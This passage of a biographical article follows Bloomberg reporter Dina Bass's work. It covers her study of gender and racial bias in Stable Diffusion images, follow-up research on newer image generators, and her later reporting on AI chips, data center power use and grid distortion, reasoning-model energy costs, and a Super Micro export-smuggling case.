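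Bloomberg's result for social workers also looks fragile. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested several versions of Stable Diffusion, and fewer than 30% of the social workers in pictures from the three oldest versions looked like women. In reality, 82% of social workers are women, and the share in Bloomberg's pictures was even higher. The two teams used different prompts, and Gupta and Brown classified gender with software instead of by eye. Either difference might explain the conflict.

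Judging gender by appearance is less of a problem with generated people than with real ones, because a generated person has no gender beyond what the picture suggests. Gender is hard to tell in some pictures, but mistakes are unlikely to explain the main results. For women to make up 39% of the doctors, the reporters would have to have mistaken women for men in nearly a third of the doctor pictures.

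The skin-tone measurements are less reliable. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, warned that raw color values mix skin tone with lighting, because image generators often add warm light, soft shadows and makeup. Balestrio used each picture's background to correct for the color of the light before measuring the face. If Stable Diffusion tends to put inmates in dim rooms, a simple color average would make their skin seem darker than it would in daylight. It's hard to know how many pictures this moved from the lighter half of the Fitzpatrick scale to the darker half. The scale itself is limited too, since it describes how skin reacts to the sun, was based on mostly white populations, and represents darker tones poorly.

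In Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), a radio interview with both reporters, Bass pointed out that the test used American data while the images behind Stable Diffusion are global, "so it's not a perfect comparison".

Studies of other image generators show how much the baseline matters. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared generated doctors with the workforce of England's National Health Service and found that men were 82% of the generated doctors but 47% of the real ones. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, however, men were 69% of the generated eye doctors and 73% of the real ones in the United States, so the images were slightly more balanced than the profession. A different baseline would change the size of Bloomberg's gap, but in few countries is the share of women among doctors as low as the 7% in Bloomberg's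 generated images.

### Stability AI's response and the training data

Stability AI told the reporters that "all AI models have inherent biases" that represent the data used to train them, Bass said on Marketplace. She added that research on other algorithms had found that a model can amplify the bias in its data.

Two months later, Seshadri and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion, whose training images were public. For each job, they measured how far the share of women was from 50%, both in the generated pictures (G) and in the training pictures (T), and took the difference:

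amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Most of the average difference of 12.57 percentage points came from the captions rather than from the model making the bias in its data worse. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. A prompt that just says "mechanic" resembles the captions that leave gender out, which mostly go with pictures of men.

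For example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, but only 10% of those whose captions did not mention gender and 10% of the generated engineers. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Few users write prompts like that, so the 0.68 figure is a lower bound.

Stability AI's explanation was therefore mostly right about gender, at least for the versions that Seshadri and colleagues tested. This is consistent with Bloomberg's finding, because Nicoletti and Bass compared the pictures with the workforce, not with the training data. If the training data shows far too few women as doctors, a model that copies it closely will too. Nicoletti made a similar point on Marketplace, calling the internet "a very skewed space".

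### Other research from the same period

Academics had reached similar conclusions before Bloomberg published. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi and colleagues found that ordinary prompts produced stereotypes even when they did not mention identity. Explicitly asking for pictures that broke the stereotype did not solve the problem, and neither did companies' guardrails.

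In March 2023, Sasha Luccioni, Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors reported that Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 overrepresented men relative to the US workforce. Bass had covered Mitchell's dismissal from Google two years earlier. Naik and Nushi's *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) cited earlier work in which Stable Diffusion was more likely than a small version of DALL-E to keep producing one gender or skin tone.

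Later in 2023, researchers at the University of Washington tested Stable Diffusion with prompts that didn't mention a job. They scored how closely its pictures of "a person" resembled its pictures of particular groups, with 1 as the most similar. Men scored 0.64 and people from Europe 0.71, while people from Africa and nonbinary people each scored 0.41. Together with Bloomberg's images of inmates, these scores suggest that the model could easily produce dark-skinned people but associated them with particular words.

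Others had already identified the problem. Nicoletti and Bass added a large test of familiar jobs, compared the results with official statistics, and showed readers the pictures.

### Whether newer models still show the pattern

Bass told Marketplace that people were already using image generators for political campaigns and for stock art, which ends up in corporate and student presentations. She said people who never see anyone like themselves in a job may feel they don't belong in it, and that police who used the programs to make pictures of suspects could cause more direct harm. She also said ethicists think companies should work on safeguards while they develop a product, instead of releasing it and trying to fix it later.

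Her broadest concern was the effect of AI producing more of the world's images. If those images are more biased than reality, she said, "you get yourself into kind of a downward spiral". The test covered one model at one time, so it could not confirm this prediction.

Gupta and Brown came closer to a test by comparing four generations of Stable Diffusion. They generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs. On average, women make up about half of the American workers in those jobs, so about half of the pictures would have shown men if they had matched the workforce.

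| Version | Men in the pictures | Average shortfall of women compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points |

The bias grew and then shrank across the four versions. The newest did better on teachers and social workers but worse on pilots, 98% of whom it showed as men. The share of generated people who looked white rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest. *BiasIG* (2026) reports fairly balanced output by sex from every model tested except Stable Diffusion 1.5, but poor racial diversity. Its results for Stable Diffusion XL differ from Gupta and Brown's, in which that version was the most male-dominated of the four.

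Other companies' products still show the pattern. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, prompted Midjourney for pictures of people in 67 occupations without specifying gender. It produced men in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job, such as "doctor", and in 65.7% when the prompt described the work instead, such as "someone who helps people in hospital". Midjourney depicted only 11 of the named occupations as female, including nurse, hairdresser and flight attendant.

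In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) tested four image generators on ten roles in anesthesiology, pain medicine and intensive care, and found large differences between them. On average, 68.5% of the people shown were men, but men were 98% of DALL-E 3's heads of anesthesiology and 44% of Midjourney's. Women were 14% of the anesthesia technicians shown by DALL-E 3 and 95% of those shown by Leonardo.

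Balestrio found an even sharper contrast in early 2026, using prompts such as "a person" instead of jobs. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image showed women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed men 70.6% of the time. The OpenAI model showed mostly women when the prompt was changed to "someone". More than 96% of the people in the two models' combined images looked white.

Newer image generators still produce stereotyped images, and several still overrepresent men in prestigious jobs. But the direction of the bias varies with the product and the wording of the prompt, so users can no longer assume it will match what Nicoletti and Bass found.

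### Awards and the GPT résumé test

In March 2024 the story was one of ten winners of the Sigma Awards, an international data journalism competition that drew 591 entries. The credits list Nicoletti, Bass, Chloe Whiteaker and Jillian Ward, an editor who later co-wrote the memo about Bass's move to AI infrastructure. The prize committee praised the story's analysis and its "well-executed and creative visuals".

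Bloomberg also won an Online Journalism Award for technology reporting by a large newsroom, which the Online News Association gave for the Stable Diffusion story and a second investigation together. In the second, Bloomberg put names associated with different demographic groups on equally qualified résumés and had OpenAI's GPT rank them for four jobs. GPT was least likely to put names distinctive of Black Americans first for a financial analyst job, and it favored women's names for a human resources job. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) credits that work to Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Nicoletti, so Bass's part in the award was the Stable Diffusion story.

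The Stable Diffusion story was also a finalist for a 2024 Gerald Loeb Award, one of the main prizes in business journalism. Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg News Is Nominated for Six Gerald Loeb Awards* (2024) lists it in the visual storytelling category, with the same four names.

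## Reporting on AI chips, data centers and energy, 2023 to 2026

Bass was writing about the electricity and chips behind AI two years before Bloomberg made them her beat. In March 2023 she and Josh Saul reported on AI's growing carbon footprint. They cited an estimate that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had taken 1.287 gigawatt-hours, about as much electricity as 120 American homes use in a year. The estimate covered only training, which happens once per model, and was small for a technology that millions of people were starting to use. Each answer a model produces takes additional electricity, and companies published little about the energy used for either training or answering.

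In May 2024 Bass and Akshat Rathi reported that Microsoft's carbon emissions were about 30% higher than in 2020, when the company promised that by 2030 it would remove more carbon from the air than it emitted. Much of the increase came from building data centers, which takes large amounts of steel, concrete and chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had called the promise a moonshot, told Bloomberg that the moon was now five times as far away.

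Bass also covered the supply of chips. A January 2024 story in Fortune's archive, on which she was the second of four reporters listed, described Sam Altman's attempt to raise money for a network of chip factories. Altman expected the shortage of AI chips to last well into the future.

### Data centers and renewable energy

In June 2024 Bloomberg published an investigation of data centers' demand for electricity around the world. The reporters wanted to test technology companies' descriptions of their data centers as "green". According to *The Hidden Power Costs of AI*, an Online News Association awards entry, the reporters combined data on the location and capacity of data centers with data on how each country generates its electricity. DC Byte, a market research firm cited in the story, summarized the concern that power companies will burn more fossil fuel if demand grows faster than clean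 energy.

The reporters concluded that in many countries, data centers were on course to need more electricity than all of the country's renewable sources produce. That conclusion depends partly on how many planned data centers companies build. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) warns that uncertain projects can distort demand forecasts.

*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) explains how a company can call itself 100% renewable by buying certificates for as much renewable electricity as it uses in a year. But its data centers also run on windless evenings, when fossil-fuel plants may be supplying the power.

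### Distorted power in nearby homes

Bloomberg's second investigation, published in December 2024, was about the quality of electricity rather than the quantity. American power companies deliver alternating current, in which the voltage rises and falls in a smooth wave 60 times a second. Computer power supplies and other electronics often draw current unevenly, which adds smaller, faster waves at multiples of that frequency, such as 120 or 180 times a second. Engineers call these harmonics, and they measure their combined size as total harmonic distortion:

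distortion = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) / V₁ × 100%

V₁ is the voltage of the main wave, and the other terms are the voltages of the harmonics. In a home with a 120-volt supply, harmonics with a combined strength of 9.6 volts would produce 8% distortion, the level engineers treat as a warning.

Sustained harmonic distortion above 8% can make electronics run hot and refrigerator motors rattle, according to *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for 'Distorted' Power Supplies*, a Bloomberg story syndicated on Energy Connects in November 2024. The damage builds up over years. Bob Marshall, chief executive of the sensor company Whisker Labs, estimated the losses at billions of dollars but said it would be nearly impossible to prove that harmonics caused a particular appliance to fail.

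Whisker Labs sells a plug-in home sensor that detects wiring faults that could start a fire. It also measures harmonics. According to heise online's *AI energy hunger*, Bloomberg analyzed readings from about 770,000 of these sensors between February and October 2024 and compared them with DC Byte's data on data centers.

More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant data center activity. Data Center Dynamics reported that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles. About 3.7 million people lived in the worst-affected areas.

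These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Companies often build data centers near cities, where most people live, so a large share of all American homes may be within 50 miles of one. A reader would need to know that share to judge whether three-quarters is unusual.

The comparisons between counties are better evidence, and CleanTechnica's *Demand for Power at Data Centers is Disrupting Harmonics* (2024) gives the most detail. In the average county, 1.7% of sensors had at least one monthly distortion reading above 8%. The share was about four times as high in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centers. In neighboring Prince William County, it was about 6% of 1,100 sensors, nearly all of them within seven miles of significant data center activity. The highest reading there was 12.9%. In York County, more than 80 miles from the nearest major data center activity, distortion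 averaged less than 3%.

Chicago fits the pattern less well. More than a third of the sensors there had high average readings over the nine months, a far larger share than in Loudoun, even though the measure appears to be stricter. If data centers were the main cause, Loudoun's share should be at least as large. Bloomberg's November story also listed Denver, Seattle and Baltimore among the worst areas, and attributed the strain on the grid to extreme weather, rising demand and old equipment. Something about the local grid probably matters too, in addition to the number of data centers.

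### The utilities' objections

Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), which supplies Chicago, said it "strongly questions the accuracy" of Whisker Labs' claims. Its spokesman pointed out that the sensors are inside homes and don't measure the grid directly. He said ComEd's equipment showed different results, but the company declined to share that data with Bloomberg. Energy Central's *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste* summarizes a separate dispute, in which Whisker Labs said 40% of homes in the area it surveyed had distorted power. ComEd replied that Whisker Labs' metrics were not industry-standard or substantiated.

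Total harmonic distortion is a standard measure, so ComEd's stronger objection is to where Whisker Labs takes its readings. The main American engineering standard sets limits for the point where a customer connects to the grid, but a sensor at a wall outlet also picks up distortion from the household's own electronics. Bloomberg answered that several sensors in the same area usually showed the problem together, which makes one faulty appliance an unlikely cause. Equipment that many neighbors own could still be responsible, and Data Center Dynamics noted that solar panels and electric cars can also produce harmonics.

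Dominion Energy, which serves much of northern Virginia, said its 200 monitoring devices consistently showed distortion within industry standards. That is far fewer devices than the 1,100 home sensors in Prince William County alone. Dominion also argued that most new data centers in Virginia have their own substation and transformer, which limit their effect on other customers. This arrangement may become less common elsewhere. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* cites an estimate that 9 to 10 gigawatts of planned American projects could connect to the lower-voltage lines that also supply homes and shops.

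Both sides had something to gain, since Whisker Labs sells the sensors and the utilities are responsible for the voltage they deliver. Measurements at the data centers could settle much of the argument, but the same review found that they are scarce for the largest sites.

In 2026, Golden and her colleagues treated Bloomberg's result as a correlation and looked for a causal effect by following changes over time. They measured how much power quality worsened around AI companies' data centers after a major model came out, then subtracted the change over the same period in areas without such data centers. They estimated that the difference was equivalent to an extra half to one outage a year. The effect on power quality reversed where data centers generated some of their own power.

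This makes it more believable that AI affects the neighbors' electricity. But the main result is for a broad index of power quality. That index also comes from Whisker Labs, so ComEd's doubts about the sensors still apply. AI companies rarely disclose where they train their models, and the best-supported estimates rest on only four models.

Bloomberg's reporters found a pattern of distorted power in homes that the utilities had not published and have not fully explained. The evidence that data centers cause the distortion is still incomplete, so "definitive" is too strong in the awards entry's claim of a "first-ever definitive link" between the two.

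### Credit and awards

Bass did not share the byline on the harmonics story, which Golden and her colleagues credit to Leonardo Nicoletti, Naureen Malik and Andre Tartar. Bass therefore most likely contributed to the June investigation of data centers and renewable energy.

The two stories together won a 2025 Gerald Loeb Award for visual storytelling. Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg News Wins 2025 Gerald Loeb Awards* (2025) names eleven journalists, including Bass, Saul, Nicoletti and the chip reporter Ian King. The pair of stories was also a finalist for the Online News Association's technology reporting award for large newsrooms.

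The RAISE Summit's 2025 speaker biography of Bass lists another honor, from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), without a year or title. The most likely match is the honorable mention that "The Climate Cost of AI" received in SABEW's *2024 Best in Business Awards*, for energy and climate coverage by a large newsroom. SABEW credited that story to "Bloomberg Staff", so the match isn't certain. The biography mentions the ethics of AI as well as its climate effects, so SABEW could instead have honored Bass for the Stable Diffusion story in a different year.

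### The new beat

By early 2025 Bass's editors thought AI infrastructure needed its own reporter. In the memo that Roush published, Frier and Ward explained that technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers and the chips to fill them. That spending had turned some chipmakers into the world's largest companies, and computer makers were redesigning their machines for generative AI. The editors also wanted coverage of what could stop the expansion, "politically, technologically and financially".

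Bass would report on major investments and geopolitical tensions, and look for scoops at hardware suppliers. The editors named Broadcom, which designs chips, including custom ones for other technology companies; Cisco, which makes networking equipment; and Dell, which builds servers. Bass would stay on Frier's team and work closely with King and Nick Turner. To show that she was already moving in this direction, the editors cited her recent stories on big technology companies' own AI chips, on data center energy, and on Stargate, OpenAI's plan for a group of very large data centers.

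Brody Ford added Microsoft to his beat, which already included Oracle, Salesforce and Adobe, and would cover it with Matt Day. Bass still did some reporting on Microsoft because it is one of the largest buyers of AI computing power.

### Chips, data centers and their investors

On October 13, 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy custom AI chips that would draw 10 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. OpenAI would design the chips and Broadcom would help develop them, with deliveries starting in late 2026 and ending by 2029. Bass and Shirin Ghaffary covered the agreement, and Fortune ran the story under a headline about Broadcom's soaring shares, which closed nearly 10% higher that day.

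A custom chip appeals to OpenAI because it can suit the company's own models and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, which dominates the market. Investors were reacting to orders that Broadcom would take years to fill and that OpenAI would have to find the money to pay for. Two months later, Broadcom's shares fell because its forecast for AI sales disappointed investors. Prowly, a database of journalists, lists that story among Bass's Bloomberg articles. It gives headlines and opening sentences but not full bylines, so Bass may have written some of the articles with colleagues.

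The listed stories are mostly from late 2025. Some are earnings reports like those Bass used to write about Microsoft, but they cover its suppliers. Dell raised its forecast for AI server shipments, and Cisco raised its revenue forecast. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, lowered its forecast, and its shares tumbled. The cause was a delay in supplying computing power under a customer's contract, not weak demand.

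Other stories follow the money into smaller companies:

| Company | Business | Reported deal |
|---|---|---|
| IREN | AI cloud computing | Microsoft to buy about $9.7 billion of capacity |
| Crusoe | Operates a Texas data center complex for OpenAI and Oracle | Raised $1.38 billion at a value of more than $10 billion |
| D-Matrix | AI chips, with backing from Microsoft | Raised $275 million at a value of $2 billion |

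Shareholders of the data center company Core Scientific voted down a takeover by CoreWeave after advisers said the price was too low. Bloomberg also reported that Intel was in preliminary talks to buy the chip startup SambaNova.

A more skeptical story was about how long AI chips will last. A company that spends $30 billion on chips and expects to use them for six years can record an expense of $5 billion a year. If better chips make them obsolete after three years, the expense is $10 billion a year, and a profitable data center may start losing money. Nobody has run the current generation of chips long enough to know which assumption is right.

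Prowly also lists two stories about Google's TPUs, AI chips that the company began developing more than ten years ago. Other companies were starting to use them to train and run their models, which made TPUs one of the strongest alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The stories fit the memo's request for scoops at hardware suppliers, since Google, one of the big buyers of chips, was becoming a supplier.

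### The energy use of reasoning models

In December 2025 Bass wrote again about AI's use of electricity, in a story with Rachel Metz that Fortune ran as "The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff". A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This often improves the answer, but the model has to produce much more text, which takes more computation.

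The story covered a study by AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce. Luccioni also co-wrote one of the 2023 studies of bias in image generators. The researchers gave 1,000 written prompts to each of 40 openly available models and measured the electricity they used. On average, models with reasoning used 30 times as much electricity as those without it or with it switched off.

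Individual models varied widely around the average. A smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 50 watt-hours for the 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 watt-hours with it on, roughly 150 times as much. OpenAI's largest open model used 5,313 watt-hours on its lowest reasoning setting and 8,504 on its highest, an increase of 60%. Its reasoning cannot be switched off completely, which partly explains the smaller gap.

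The researchers could not test the models behind the most popular commercial chatbots in the same way, because outsiders can't run them on their own equipment. The conclusion the study supports is therefore narrower than the headline. It found that reasoning can multiply the energy a model uses, and that developers or users could save most of that energy by turning reasoning off for simple questions. It doesn't show how much electricity the industry as a whole uses for reasoning.

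### Super Micro and the export controls

The "geopolitical tensions" in the memo are mostly about who may buy advanced chips. The United States restricts their export, especially to China, but approves some buyers. According to a story on Prowly's list, the startup Firebird received American approval to use Nvidia chips for a supercomputer in Armenia.

On March 19, 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, which builds servers containing Nvidia's AI chips, known as GPUs. Prosecutors accused him of getting around the rules. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, reported that the indictment did not name the company or its chief executive, Charles Liang.

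According to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026), prosecutors said Liaw and two others associated with Super Micro had sold US-assembled servers to a company in Southeast Asia, then arranged for the servers to go on to customers in China. Super Micro's shares plunged the next day. Liaw left the board and, on April 1, pleaded not guilty, Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. By April 7 the company had begun an internal investigation, according to Gerut's *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (2026).

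Bass covered Super Micro in the aftermath of the arrest, but it is unclear how much of Bloomberg's reporting on the charges was hers.

### Current role

The most recent dated record of Bass's work is an index entry from July 22, 2026. She was probably still covering AI infrastructure that summer, and there is no known announcement of another move. Prowly still lists her as bureau chief, her old title.
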